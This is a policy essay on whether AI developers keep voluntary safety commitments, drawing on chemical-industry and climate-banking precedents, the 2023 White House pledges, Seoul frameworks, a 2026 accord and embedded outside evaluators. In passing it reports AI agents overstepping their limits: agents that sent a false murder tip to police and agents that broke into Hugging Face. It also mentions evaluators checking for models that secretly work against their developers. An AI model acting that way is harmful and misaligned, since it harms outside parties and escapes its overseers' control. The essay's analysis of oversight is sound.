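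PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that the Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and no vote has been reported since. House members introduced a companion bill the same day. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating the final version in November, and it is unclear whether the exemption is still in it. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

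## Whether developers keep commitments that nobody can enforce

Few voluntary AI bodies can impose a strong sanction, so most commitments last only as long as companies choose to keep them. AI companies reveal little about their conduct, which makes it hard to measure whether they keep their commitments. The American chemical industry offers a better test because the law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not their owners have promised to reduce them.

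### Responsible Care

Americans lost trust in chemical companies during the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

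Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, which covers more than 95% of the industry's production, to follow 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

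A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They divided the pounds of each chemical a plant released by the size of spill that requires an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 for rubbing alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. They then estimated the normal score that year for a plant of the same size making the same kind of product. If the estimate was 8, this plant was dirtier than its peers, and its relative performance improved only if the gap narrowed.

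King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter version that compared each firm with its own record. That version relied only on firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of these. The findings are therefore fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

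Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction. The programme probably did not cause it, because after 1990 non-members began cutting emissions faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong to the programme. They had the most to learn from it and the most to hide. King and Lenox describe how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders.

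The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions. Members may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme might also have improved things the emissions data do not capture, such as emergency planning.

### Outside certification

The association later tightened the programme. In 2002 its vice president told Duke's student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification.

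*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, examines whether certification made plants safer. It uses data from 1996 to 2010 on 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms, some in the programme and some not. It compares the change in accidents among members after 2005 with the change among non-members. For example, if accidents per hundred plants fell from three to two among members and from four to three among non-members, the estimated effect of certification would be zero, because both groups improved by the same amount.

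They found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, and certification might have reduced routine pollution even if it did not prevent accidents. But the result is evidence against the idea that hiring an outside checker is enough to fix a weak programme. A certifier may confirm that a company has a management system without checking whether it works.

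King is more hopeful about checks backed by outside pressure. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had the backing of a federal regulator, fits this description.

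The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). This figure has the same weakness as the advertising of the 1990s, since it does not show how much non-members cut their emissions.

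### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies state that they intend to keep the commitments until regulations cover substantially the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

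The average score was 53.3% of the 30 available points. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | Watermark AI-generated sound and images or record their origin | 92.2% |
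| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Study bias and privacy, protect children, support safety teams | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about dangers with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its dangers | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and public education | 35% |
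| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34.4% |
| Security of model weights | Protect the files that would let a thief run the model | 22.9% |

The top score is misleading because half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and most of these earned full marks for having nothing to watermark. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of those eight sit on C2PA's steering committee, so they were following a standard they had helped to write.

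The score for security of model weights is also uncertain, though it is the lowest either way. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference matches the effect of changing Palantir's score from zero, as given in the text, to 100%, as shown in a chart.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A developer with excellent security could score zero because it kept its defences secret from potential thieves. The scores can also be too generous. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

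Companies' own accounts are a poor substitute for independent assessment. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing information beyond what was disclosed publicly. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

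The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap is circular, because belonging to the Forum helped a company earn the point for joining a group that shares information about risks. But that point explains at most 3.3 of the almost 34 percentage points. The members are also large or specialised AI companies with more staff to write reports, and four of them had founded the Forum before the scoring period was half over, which suggests they were already interested in AI safety. The scores therefore cannot show that membership improved any company's conduct.

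Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the scores can't establish whether the pledge changed their behavior. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing practices.

### The Seoul safety frameworks

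The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, included one promise that is much easier to check. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which risks the company will test for, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The deadline was the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025). Four more companies had joined the original 16 by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

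Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks before the summit, in September and December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, the month of the summit. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Magic, a start-up, was the only other company with a framework by September 2024, and 13 signatories had yet to publish the frameworks they had promised.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least 12 companies that have published or announced a framework, more than half of them in 2025. At least seven companies therefore did so in the last six weeks before the deadline or after it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI by March 2025, so they were on time or at most a few weeks late.

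Eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai). Judging by METR's list, the other five were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. METR still listed twelve published frameworks in June 2026, though it may not have updated the page recently.

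Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not fully kept their commitments, citing Mistral, Meta and xAI as examples. Meta and xAI had frameworks on METR's list within weeks, so counting published documents makes compliance look better than it was.

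*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the content of 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored poorly. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural in a young field, since their criteria draw on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed risk for decades. The more damaging finding is that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them.

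Suppose a developer promises to add "appropriate safeguards" if its model becomes dangerously good at hacking, then adds a filter that blocks half of all malicious requests. Nobody can show that the developer broke its promise, because it never defined "appropriate". If it had promised to block 95% of malicious requests in an outside test, anyone who saw the result could tell whether it had kept its promise.

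The most demanding promise in the Seoul text is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep its risks below the threshold. A company can repeat this promise in its framework without giving anything up. It has to give something up only when a valuable model crosses the threshold, and it can move the threshold because each company sets its own.

### The White House accord of September 2026

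On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but did not sign the accord.

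The text is only 308 words long, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The text describes four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models. CNA reported that members of the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for each layer.

| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
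|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure models do not hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
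| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The wording varies in strength. The companies "agreed" to form the team and hire the auditor, and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet on time. A company whose committee missed the January date and met in March could still say that it had aimed for January.

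The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the text, the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. They say they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

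The safety accord between the White House and major AI developers has no penalties. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, and the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies.

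Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the 2023 commitments had specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the 2026 accord lacks. She is right that the 2023 text was more specific. It listed the dangers that testers should look for, including a model's ability to copy itself. But the 2026 accord is better on timing, because the 2023 commitments set no deadlines.

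The deadlines will make some failures obvious, such as Meta not having hired an auditor by December 31. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Arden could meet the deadline by hiring a small firm to examine one control on one model. The auditor reports to Arden's board committee, and nothing journalists have quoted from the accord requires Arden to publish the findings. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned in the same report that companies could put undue pressure on evaluators they had hired.

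The government has shown that it can put pressure on companies without a penalty clause. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional". It cited no rule requiring either, but a company that needs the administration's goodwill might not want to argue.

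As of early December 2026, the first deadlines are still weeks away, so there are no results yet. In October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Google and Meta described their existing or updated practices, while Nvidia and xAI did not respond to the Associated Press.

### Do companies keep only the promises that pay?

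Sceptics often argue that companies keep the commitments that help their business and drop those that only cost them money. The 2023 scores give this some support. Under the commitment on public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the descriptions to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only they had tested their models for every danger on the list.

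Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. Both gave companies a reason to cut pollution whether or not they belonged to the Responsible Care programme.

But other results do not fit this pattern. Protecting model weights has the lowest score, although weights are among a developer's most valuable property and this should be the easiest promise to keep. Companies probably do protect their weights but say little about how. Half of the companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, which are also in a company's interest and work better when more people know about them. No company earned the point for helping the public understand AI, though doing so should cost a large developer very little. Some of these failures probably come from vague wording or lack of attention.

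There is even less evidence that companies drop costly commitments, because nobody has scored the same companies on the same indicators twice. A company that scored zero in December 2024 may never have started, so the score does not show that it dropped anything. After Trump won the 2024 election, the government that had asked for the 2023 commitments was about to leave office. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would continue, and only some explicitly said yes. Inflection AI said its commitments remained. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean they withdrew, and Anthropic later published a page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done.

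In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development. This is the clearest example of a developer changing a demanding commitment, but one case cannot establish a pattern.

A promise can also become harder to keep without any change in its wording. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". If Arden replaces its best model once a year, a 30-day outside test takes up about 8% of the time between models. If Arden does so every 60 days, the test takes up half. A company could sincerely agree to the test while on a yearly schedule, then find it intolerable after moving to a 60-day one.

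On this reasoning, the accord's signatories will probably hire their auditors on time. An auditor costs little compared with a training run and may reassure investors, which matters to a company such as Anthropic that has filed to sell shares to the public. Keeping their commitments will be harder when an auditor finds, shortly before a release, that a control does not work.

### What a public promise leaves behind

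A commitment can also be useful when companies keep it badly, because it gives outsiders something to measure. Wang and colleagues took their indicators from the companies' own promises, so the companies could hardly object that someone else had invented the standard. The Seoul commitments included a deadline, so outsiders could report that eight companies had missed it.

Responsible Care shows how such evidence can lead to change. The programme's failures were visible enough for King and Lenox to measure, and the association then introduced stricter rules. King cites a federal report that credits their research with directly helping to improve the programme, though the finding on accidents is a reason to be cautious about how much it improved.

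Promises may also strengthen employees' position. A safety engineer who wants to delay a launch can point to a public document that the chief executive signed, which is a better argument than a personal opinion. Evidence of how often this works is hard to find, because companies rarely announce that an engineer persuaded them to delay a launch. The known cases tend to be those where staff lost. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers, who wrote that "fear and unclear rules" were holding back safety work. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking its policies on sensitive information.

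The link to later law is better documented. Stelling and colleagues find that new legislation increasingly builds on companies' safety frameworks by making them part of reporting requirements. A voluntary framework can then have legal consequences. But if the law requires Arden to follow its own framework, and the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the regulator will find a breach as hard to prove as everyone else does. The legal requirement also gives Arden a new reason to keep the wording vague.

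A voluntary promise can outlast a binding rule. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and his administration cancelled the requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government. The voluntary commitments from 2023 remain in force on paper, because nobody cancelled them and the regulations that were supposed to replace them have not arrived.

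A promise can satisfy the public before anyone has checked whether it was kept. All 16 companies could say that they had signed the White House commitments, although their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. King and Lenox described this kind of smoke screen in the chemical industry. They could detect it only because federal law made members and non-members publish the same data, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no duty to publish comparable safety results, so researchers still cannot compare the conduct of companies that signed a commitment with that of companies that refused.

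## What happens when developers can leave

A developer that dislikes a safety standard can leave the body or try to change the standard by complaining, voting or proposing something better. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called these options "exit" and "voice". Others pay more attention to a member that might leave, but a member that can leave easily has less reason to spend months arguing. Hirschman started from the example of the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained most effectively had moved their goods to the road.

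Hirschman also pointed out that some things are hard to leave completely. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school still live among people it taught poorly. Similarly, if a rival's model causes a disaster, public anger and hurried new laws will affect a developer whether or not it belongs to a safety body. The developer therefore has a reason to care how well the body works, but this is a weaker reason to stay, since it benefits from its rivals' caution even as a non-member.

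### Three developers and one standard

Suppose membership of a body is worth 6 to each of three developers, A, B and C. The burden of each unit of the safety standard is 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C, perhaps because C has few safety staff. A developer stays as long as its total burden is no more than membership is worth. A therefore accepts a standard of up to 6 ÷ 1 = 6, B up to 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4, and C up to 6 ÷ 3 = 2. For simplicity, suppose that a developer that leaves makes no safety effort.

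| Standard | Who stays | Total effort | Effort of the least careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B and C | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 |
| 4 | A and B | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 |
| 6 | A | 1 × 6 = 6 | 0 |

If total effort matters, as it would if each company's precautions prevented a separate set of accidents, 4 is the best standard, even though it drives C out. A standard of 2 is best if the least careful developer determines the risk, because one stolen or badly guarded model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. People who agree on every number in the table can still want different standards if they disagree about which kind of danger AI poses.

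A larger membership benefit raises the highest standard each developer will accept. If membership is worth 9, A accepts a standard of up to 9, B up to 6 and C up to 3. A standard of 3 then keeps all three developers and yields 9 units, more than the body could get at any standard before. At a benefit of 12, C accepts 4. But changing only C's incentives may take fewer resources. If a big customer made membership worth 12 to C, or if A and B gave C ready-made tests that halved its costs, all three would accept a standard of 4, for a total of 12.

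The benefit of membership may also depend on who else belongs. Suppose each developer gains 2 from membership for every member in the body, so each gains 6 when all three belong. If the body raises the standard from 2 to 3, C would lose 9 by complying and gain 6 from membership, so it leaves. The others would then gain 4 each. B would lose 4.5 by complying, so it leaves too. A would then lose 3 and gain 2, so it also leaves. A and B would both have accepted the higher standard if C had stayed.

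The body could stop this by returning to a standard of 2 as soon as C left, since A and B would still accept that. This works only if members leave because of the standard. If membership itself costs each member 7, for instance because it attracts lawsuits, even a standard of zero will not keep anyone.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A climate group for banks shows how a cascade of exits can happen. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative to get banks to cut the carbon footprint of their loans and investments. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Rivals seem to have followed each other into the alliance. DBS was the first bank in Singapore to join, in October 2021, and two others, OCBC and UOB, joined a year later, according to Singapore Law Watch.

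Banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in quick succession. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the other five of the six largest American banks had left by the second week of January 2025. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership breached antitrust rules, and Singapore Law Watch describes banks leaving because they feared lawsuits. The departures spread to Canada and then to other countries, according to ESG Dive (2025). HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in the summer of 2025.

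The alliance responded by loosening its rules. In April 2025 it issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility over climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), and stopped requiring every member to align its lending with a 1.5°C limit on warming. Banks kept leaving. In August the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on replacing the membership body with published guidance, which it called the most appropriate way to keep supporting banks. The alliance paused its work during the vote, according to UNEP FI. Members approved the change, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Its guidance stayed online for any bank to use.

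This sequence fits the case where membership itself is the burden. Looser rules made the promise easier to keep, but a bank that stayed was just as exposed to a hostile politician or a lawsuit as before. The alliance may also have loosened its rules too late, or the banks may have lost interest in climate targets and found the legal threat a convenient reason to leave.

A similar group for asset managers kept going by making bigger concessions. It suspended its activities in January 2025, around the time that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it dropped its main demand, that members commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero emissions by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

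Banks that left the alliance did not always drop their climate targets. Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 target and its interim targets for 2030, but the other five large American banks still had theirs when the environmental group Sierra Club published *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club also judged the banks' targets too weak to meet global climate goals, so keeping them may not have been difficult.

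The comparison with AI is limited, most obviously by politics. American political pressure pushed banks out of the alliance, but in 2026 the White House asked AI companies to sign its own accord. Membership of a safety body therefore seems to carry less political risk now, though a future administration could treat the same body as a cartel.

The banks also had less to lose by leaving. They could still use the alliance's guidance as non-members, whereas a company that left the Frontier Model Forum might stop receiving warnings about new jailbreaks. No single bank mattered much among nearly 150, but if one of six frontier developers leaves a safety body, the body may no longer cover a large part of the risk it was set up to control.

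### What refusing the EU code cost Meta

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the best-known case of a frontier developer staying out. So far, Meta seems to have lost little except signatories' simpler way of proving compliance with the AI Act. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a company outside the code should show how its own measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's. The Commission also warned that such a company may receive more requests for information.

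The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% of 2024 revenue (about $165 billion) would be close to $5 billion. Signing would mainly have made a dispute less likely and might have reduced a fine, but it would not have protected Meta from being fined for breaking the Act. Meta has suffered no publicly known penalty for refusing, though the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, which is too short to finish a contested case.

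Other companies signed even though Meta did not, probably because the benefit of signing came from a regulator and did not shrink when a rival stayed out.

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord 14 months after it refused the code. Neither imposes duties as specific as the code's. When there are several voluntary agreements, a company can join the least demanding ones and still describe itself as taking part.

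### Anthropic's revised promise to pause

A company can also drop its own commitment without leaving any organization. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its rivals.

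Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that had paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI. They write that each company can slow only its own work, so one that paused alone could lose years of work while the danger stayed the same.

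They also point to Anthropic's financial commitments. The Information estimates that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments last for years. A company with bills of that size will find it very hard to stop, whatever its policy.

Critics of the change worried about losing a clear threshold. Chris Painter of METR, the AI evaluation non-profit, told Time magazine that without one, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Unlike the old promise, the new condition also fails when two developers are equally advanced. If both adopt it, neither has a lead, so neither has promised to pause, however dangerous their models are. Yet a pause would be most useful in a close race. If each developer instead promised to pause if the other did, both could stop together.

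Anthropic also judges its own lead. In its defence, it might not have kept its old promise when tested. Saying in advance when it will not stop is at least more honest than breaking its word later. The revised policy also relies on regular risk reports, which outsiders can challenge if they have access.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' work. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been passed. METR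 can publish this disagreement, but it cannot make Anthropic act on it.

### The promise that a rival matched

Rivals can also copy each other's promises. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise the same day. The promise doesn't delay any releases, so it is much easier for a company to accept than a pause. OpenAI had another reason to match it, because it needed to look careful after its agents attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

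Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. The rule is sensible, but an evaluator can depend on a company in other ways, and Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI.

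According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. Anthropic settled on three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level, where an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is at the highest level.

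OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo's terms at OpenAI differ widely from METR's at Anthropic, although the promises are similar.

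| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date announced | Four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
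| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI also restricts how its assessors use conversations with staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. In return, Apollo has the right to explain these limits publicly, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

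Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

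In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which requires much less, and did not mention the pledge. This seems a fair criticism of the programme so far. But the pledge to match a rival's promise had no deadline or agreed text, and nobody defined what would count as a match, so OpenAI can call the programme a first step indefinitely.

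Anthropic's more generous terms have not yet been fully tested. The main result of METR's work there, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that the assessment had begun well before the September promise and was separate from it.

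OpenAI and Anthropic chose their evaluators, and either company can probably end the arrangement more easily than it could escape a law. OpenAI could let Apollo's four months run out and not invite any evaluator back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided. Evaluators can also leave, though. If METR left Anthropic over redactions, journalists and lawmakers would want to know why, but METR would lose its access to the company.

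Employees may also be less willing to speak up. Two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a repost of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an assessor will learn less from staff who fear being fired for talking.

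### Leaving a consortium and leaving a multistakeholder body

Different members often leave first in the two kinds of body. In the three-developer example, the developer with the highest costs leaves first, so the standard survives but covers fewer companies. In multistakeholder bodies, some of the strictest members have left first. Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, and the privacy groups left the NTIA talks on facial recognition. These departures are closer to what Hirschman saw on the Nigerian railways, where the most demanding customers left first.

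A multistakeholder body can usually replace a member that leaves. After Access Now left, the Partnership could recruit another digital rights group, although a newcomer might know less or be more willing to compromise. If Anthropic left the Frontier Model Forum, the Forum could not find an equivalent replacement. It would lose Anthropic's fees and any warnings Anthropic had been sharing, and its practices would no longer cover some of the world's most capable models.

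A multistakeholder body mostly loses credibility when a critic leaves, but what it loses when a company leaves depends on what the body does. Yahoo and MTN have withdrawn from the Global Network Initiative, so it can no longer assess them, which probably matters more than losing their input in meetings.

Outsiders are also more likely to hear about it when a campaign group leaves than when a company does. A campaign group wants people to know why it left, so it publishes a letter, while a company has good reason to leave quietly. Other members of a consortium would notice when the company's warnings stopped, but the public might learn of its exit only from a changed list of members. If the company stayed but stopped sharing, even the other members might take a while to notice.

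### Proposed remedies

A notice period keeps a member bound by its duties for some time after it announces it is leaving. The Paris climate agreement requires a year's notice. For an AI body, the notice period would have to be longer than the gap between model releases. If Arden, the invented developer, releases a model every 60 days, a 30-day notice period might not cover a single release, but a year would cover about six.

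However, if each 30-day test costs Arden $200 million in lost sales, serving out the year would cost it $1.2 billion. Arden might prefer to break the rule and resign immediately, so the notice period has to be in a contract that a court will enforce. A long notice period could also deter Arden from joining.

Duties that outlast membership work best when they do not stop the company from selling anything. A former member could keep protecting the secrets its rivals shared, finish the test of any model it had already submitted, and let evaluators publish what they found before it left. The right to publish is probably the most useful of these, because a company that ended an evaluation to avoid a bad report would still get the report and would also face questions about its timing. A duty to keep delaying releases would be much harder to enforce and would raise more problems under competition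 law.

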